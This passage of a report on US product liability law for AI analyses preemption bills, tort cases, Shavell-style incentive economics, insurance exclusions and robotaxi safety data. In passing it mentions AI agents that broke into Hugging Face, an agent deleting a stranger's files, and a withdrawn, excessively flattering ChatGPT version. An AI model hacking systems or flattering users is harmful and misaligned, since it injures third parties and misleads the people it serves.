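GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would block state laws related to AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI and give the courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to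 mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this bill would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

Whether an override would end injury claims depends on its wording, because most product liability law comes from judges. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman, and her husband said the motor should have had a guard. A federal statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Supreme Court held that this wording did not bar his claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient. The statute in that case overrode state "requirements", and the Court held that these included the duties judges enforce in injury cases.

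A federal override in the style of *Sprietsma* could displace special state statutes like A5607 and AB 316 while leaving ordinary product liability law in place. People injured by robots would lose little, because ordinary law already serves them, but chatbot users would lose the statutes that were meant to settle in their favour whether a chatbot is a product.

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, which already applies to automated vehicles, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2017 but never passed the Senate, included a clause preserving common-law claims. After *Geier*,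 such a clause helps but does not guarantee that a claim will survive. If a federal standard for robotaxis offered two ways of detecting pedestrians, a company that chose one might defeat the claim that it should have used the other.

### Would chatbots face stricter rules than robots?

New Jersey's A5607 might make liability depend on embodiment. If it passed and the courts read it literally, the man could recover from the chatbot's provider without proving a defect, while the maker of the dispenser that put the tablets in his cup could still require him to prove one. Because robots' victims already have strict liability, a legislator could defend giving chatbot users the same claim, but that reason wouldn't justify giving them a better one. The literal reading would also invite the strongest constitutional challenge, since it would make a company pay for harmful words however careful it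 had been.

The software agent that ordered his sachets could fall outside both sets of new rules. The hacking bill would not apply, because the agent used the pharmacy's form with permission. A5607 would apply only if the agent counted as a chatbot. His lawyer could argue that it did if he had given it instructions in a chat window, but that would be harder to argue if the agent had silently monitored his prescriptions. The same model making the same mistake could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether it had a chat interface. A talking robot might fall under the chatbot law for what it says and ordinary product liability law for what its arm does.

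The AI LEAD Act would avoid most of these problems by covering AI systems of every kind. Of the bills before Congress, it would come closest to making embodiment irrelevant to whether an AI system counts as a product.

| Measure | What it covers | Standard | Who can sue or enforce | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Software alone or in machines | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability | Individuals and attorneys general | Senate committee |
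| AI Agent Accountability Act | Agents that hack | Knowledge for operators, reasonable safeguards for developers | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | AI agents | Easier claims for third parties | Third parties | Draft |
| GUARD Act | Chatbots | Criminal bans protecting minors | Prosecutors | Approved by Senate committee |
| Lummis bill | AI that professionals use | Shield for developers that disclose specifications | Limits clients' claims | Introduced June 2025 |
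| Obernolte–Trahan draft | State laws on AI development | Three-year override | Not a liability rule | Draft |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbots | Liability despite all reasonable care | Users | Assembly committee |
| California AB 316 | Software and machines | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone with an existing claim | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Automated decisions | Fault shared in discrimination cases | Discrimination claimants | Enacted |

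## How does the difference in liability affect incentives for safe design?

A company that thinks only about money will pay for a safety precaution in a robot or chatbot if it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. At least when courts are accurate, standard economic theory doesn't support the conclusion that strict liability will make robots safe while negligence leaves chatbots dangerous.

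### Care and activity

The theory comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who separated how careful a company is from how much of a risky activity it carries on. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. The best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h.

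Under strict liability, the company pays for both care and harm, so it wants to minimise the same total and chooses x\*. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if its care falls below the court's standard. If the court sets that standard at x\*, the company again chooses x\*, because spending less would expose it to the whole cost of accidents and spending more would gain it nothing.

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much a product is used. Suppose a company runs tray-carrying robots in care homes. The best precautions cost $2 a trip, and even with them each trip causes $3 of harm on average. One more trip would be worth $4 to the home. Under negligence, a company that takes these precautions doesn't pay for the harm, so it can charge as little as $2 and the home buys the trip. Under strict liability, the company has to charge at least $5, so someone carries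 the tray by hand instead. Strict liability gives the better result here because the trip costs $5 in total, including the harm, and is worth only $4.

The benefit from z trips is b(z). Under strict liability, trips continue until the benefit of one more falls to x\* + p(x\*)h, while under negligence they continue until it falls to x\*. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the same point about taxis. If careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, fares are too low and people take too many rides.

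Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. An AI developer's staff might clean the training data thoroughly or skim it, and a jury may never find out which. Under strict liability the developer pays for the resulting accidents either way, so it has a reason to clean the data thoroughly. This is a good argument for strict liability for AI models, with or without bodies.

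But product liability is less strict than the rule in Shavell's model. In states that use a risk-utility test, a company with a reasonable design usually pays nothing for the harm its product still causes. A robot maker there has much the same incentive as a careful company under negligence, and so may deploy too many robots.

Victims also choose how much to expose themselves to risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability works better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. There is little reason to want visitors to a care home to walk around less to avoid robots. But a chatbot's user decides how many medical questions to ask, and would have less reason to hold back if the company paid for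 every mistake. This is a modest reason for stricter liability when robots hit bystanders than when chatbots give their users bad answers. It doesn't justify more lenient treatment of a software agent that deletes a stranger's files, because the stranger did nothing to invite the risk.

### Do markets and regulators already do the work?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability improves safety only to the extent that it adds to the pressure companies already face from customers and regulators. Buyers wanted electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, so carmakers began fitting it before the law required them to. Liability may have been unnecessary in that case. It might still be needed to get manufacturers to fit a lawnmower shield that stops flying stones, if neither buyers nor regulators understand what the shield is for.

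The benefits of product liability also have to justify its legal costs. For every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worthwhile for widely sold products, where market forces and regulation tend to be strong.

Their evidence comes from periods when liability grew quickly. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to more than 200 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine's safety did not change.

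Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even without liability and vaccine makers have few alternative designs to choose from. They add that markets react late. For example, defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that customers and regulators then act on. In interviews from the early 1980s, executives of large firms indicated that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

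Goldberg and Zipursky's main objection is that the studies compared strict liability with negligence rather than with no product liability at all. Polinsky and Shavell replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics had cited no study in which product liability reduced accidents.

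The objection is correct, but it makes the studies more relevant to AI. A ruling that chatbots are products would move their users' claims from negligence to strict liability, which is the change the studies examined. If that change had little effect on aircraft, the same may be true of chatbots. The studies are much less relevant to those who can't recover damages at all, such as a business whose claim is barred by the economic loss rule.

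Polinsky and Shavell are more favourable to liability when a company injures strangers rather than customers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizza poisons people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Robots and self-driving cars often endanger strangers, while chatbots mostly endanger their own users, so by this argument liability adds more to the incentive for safe design in robots and cars. Software agents can also harm strangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier. Yet American tort law often gives victims of software agents the least protection, because their losses tend to be financial.

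Customer pressure also works only if customers know which product is dangerous. Shavell shows that if they know only the average risk, a company gains nothing by being safer than its rivals, because nobody will pay more for a difference they can't see. Few people can tell which of two chatbots is more likely to misread a prescription. Robotaxi companies in California need state permits, while chatbots face far fewer binding safety rules. By these two standards, liability adds more to the incentive to design safe chatbots than to design safe robotaxis. Sharkey suggests using liability as a transitional measure, since lawsuits can produce the information regulators need to write good standards.

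### One safeguard, two channels

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $300,000 and would prevent $600,000 of expected harm from robots and the same amount from hosted software. A robot maker expects to pay for all the harm its machines cause, while a software seller expects to pay for 30 per cent of the harm from its software.

| What the company sells | Liability the safeguard avoids | Cost | Does it buy? |
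|---|---|---|---|
| Robots only | $600,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Software only | $180,000 | $300,000 | No |
| The same model in both | $780,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

The software seller leaves out a safeguard that prevents twice as much harm as it costs because it expects to pay for only 30 per cent of that harm. Under negligence law, if courts were accurate and victims could recover all their losses, omitting the safeguard would be careless and the seller would pay the full $600,000. The share is lower because victims face obstacles to recovering even from a careless company, such as the economic loss rule, liability caps and free-speech defences, and because some never sue. The seller would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay for more than half the harm.

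A company that sells both robots and chatbots protects its chatbot's users mainly because it faces strict liability for its robots. Strict liability for robots could therefore make disembodied AI safer too, if both products use the same model and the company builds the safeguard into that model.

The company may prefer to spend the money on a different safeguard. Suppose a $100,000 hardware guard, such as a bumper that cuts the motors, would prevent the same $600,000 of harm from the robots as the model safeguard, but none of the harm from the software. The company would buy the guard because it leaves the company $500,000 better off, compared with $480,000 for the model safeguard. It wouldn't then add the model safeguard, which would cost $300,000 and save the company only another $180,000. For society, the model safeguard would have been worth $900,000 after its cost, compared with $500,000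 for the guard.

### Cutting liability without cutting harm

A company can also reduce its liability by selling software instead of a physical device. Suppose the maker of the pill dispenser could instead sell an app that tells patients when to take their tablets, and that either product would cause $400,000 of harm. If the maker pays for all the harm from the dispenser but only 30 per cent of the harm from the app, selling the app saves it $280,000 in damages. It would switch to the app even if the dispenser earned $200,000 more before damages.

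Moving the dispenser's model to a data centre would do less to reduce liability, because the company that sells the machine would still be liable for all of it. The move could matter if that company is too small to pay the damages. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A firm with $1 million, for example, has little financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident. If the seller can't pay, the victim would need a claim against the model's developer, which might argue that it supplied a service rather than a product.

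Disclaimers are even cheaper. Suppose the software seller can spend $5,000 to put a disclaimer under every answer, and this reduces its expected share of the harm from 30 to 20 per cent. With $600,000 of preventable harm, the seller saves $60,000 in damages, but the disclaimer makes people safer only if they act on it. The disclaimer also reduces what the real safeguard would save the seller from $180,000 to $120,000, which makes the seller even less likely to buy the safeguard.

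Keeping a human nominally in charge can have a similar effect. The jury in *Benavides* put two thirds of the blame on the driver. Suppose a car that needs a supervising driver causes $900,000 of harm and a driverless version causes $400,000. If the maker pays for a third of the harm in the first case and all of it in the second, the more dangerous car costs the maker $100,000 less. A large punitive award, like the one against Tesla, would remove that advantage. An approval button on a software agent raises the same problem. It protects users who read what they approve, but its main effect on other users is to create evidence against them.

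These distortions follow from the assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured them in AI companies.

### A rule designed for robots

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Operators and victims pay for accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays when neither was negligent. This gives manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research. The price of a robot also includes the expected cost of accidents that happen despite careful use, which should lead operators to use robots only when the benefits justify that price.

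The proposal restores the effect on activity that a risk-utility test loses. Its weakness is that a maker might gain by designing a machine whose operators are easy to blame. In a crash like the one in Key Largo, the driver's negligence could leave the manufacturer owing little, which would give it little reason to design for drivers who stop watching the road. The proposal rests on a formal model, so its conclusions depend on the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how manufacturers behave.

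### Lessons from medical implants

Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Large suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared how innovation changed in implants and elsewhere after suppliers' liability risk rose. Implant innovation fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

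A developer that sells a general model to millions of people may see robot makers as DuPont saw Vitek, as small customers that expose it to large lawsuits. It could refuse to supply them instead of making the model safer. The comparison with other technologies is fairly good evidence that liability caused the decline in innovation, but it doesn't show how liability affected injuries, and AI companies may respond differently.

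In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading medical device firms. They found that defendants became less likely to introduce new products, and so did other firms selling the same kinds of device. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and patenting did not slow. Companies may have kept inventing while becoming more cautious about what they sold. This caution could have harmed or helped patients, depending on whether the devices kept off the market were safe.

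### What companies changed after lawsuits

In October 2024, as Megan Garcia was suing over her son's death, Character Technologies announced new protections, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line. A year later it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then a judge had let Garcia's suit proceed, but federal regulators had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and senators had proposed banning them for minors. The timing can't show which of these mattered most.

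The timing is more informative for OpenAI. The Raine family sued in late August 2025, and within about a week the company announced parental controls, which it launched in September. The federal inquiry began after the announcement, so regulation is a less likely trigger, but the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to the threat of damages or to the publicity. Bad publicity can evidently lead a company to change a model without a lawsuit, since OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT that April, within days of releasing it, after users complained.

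No court had decided whether ChatGPT was a product when OpenAI made these changes. If the suit did influence the company, it did so even though the claim was uncertain.

Tesla made its largest change to Autopilot before the *Benavides* verdict. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls. Two California juries had found for Tesla earlier that year, so regulation is a more likely cause of the recall than liability.

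Settlement terms can also change products. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the tobacco settlements cost hundreds of billions of dollars and transformed how companies marketed cigarettes. A settlement that required age checks would affect design more directly than damages would.

### Insurance

Insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if every company pays the same premium, but preserves it if safer companies pay less. Some insurers are declining to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy contains one must pay the excluded claims itself. This gives a rich company a strong reason to prevent harm, but the victims of a company with few assets to pay a judgment may go unpaid.

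The exclusions depend on what the AI generates, not on whether it has a body. They clearly apply to a chatbot, but an insurer and a robot maker could argue about whether they apply to the pill dispenser, whose model writes a schedule that a motor carries out.

California requires companies testing driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, but no similar general requirement applies to chatbots. Insurers' exclusions for AI suggest that they find its risks hard to price, or fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. The exclusions are not evidence that liability has made AI safer or more dangerous.

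### Could liability delay safer machines?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that face these suits, calls heavy liability for new technology an "innovation tax". The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues more carefully that a new product may be safer overall but dangerous in unfamiliar ways, and that companies will have less reason to introduce it if courts are biased against unfamiliar dangers.

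Small aircraft may be an example. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study that found strict liability increased the accident rate because it depressed sales of new planes, and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones.

Waymo's record shows that delaying driverless cars could lead to more injuries. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. The cars drove only in areas Waymo had chosen. The figures are evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in those areas, but they can't show that liability made them safe, because no comparable fleet operates without it. Permits and reputation were also incentives for safety. After the dragging accident in 2023, California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise, which stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state.

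This worry is less serious when the machine is much safer than a person. Suppose human drivers cause $1 million of harm over some distance and pay for half of it, while a robotaxi company pays for all the harm its cars cause. If its cars cause $700,000 of harm over the same distance, they are safer than the human drivers, but the company pays $200,000 more than those drivers do. If its cars cause only $200,000 of harm, the company pays $300,000 less, despite the stricter rule. Liability is most likely to hold back machines that are only slightly safer than people. That could still matter, since a company may have to get through that stage before its machines become much safer.

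Lawmakers could respond by reducing liability for robotaxis or by increasing it for human drivers. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to exempt dangerous activities from strict liability merely because they are common. If courts applied that argument to driving, a robotaxi company would no longer be at a disadvantage for paying the full cost of its accidents.
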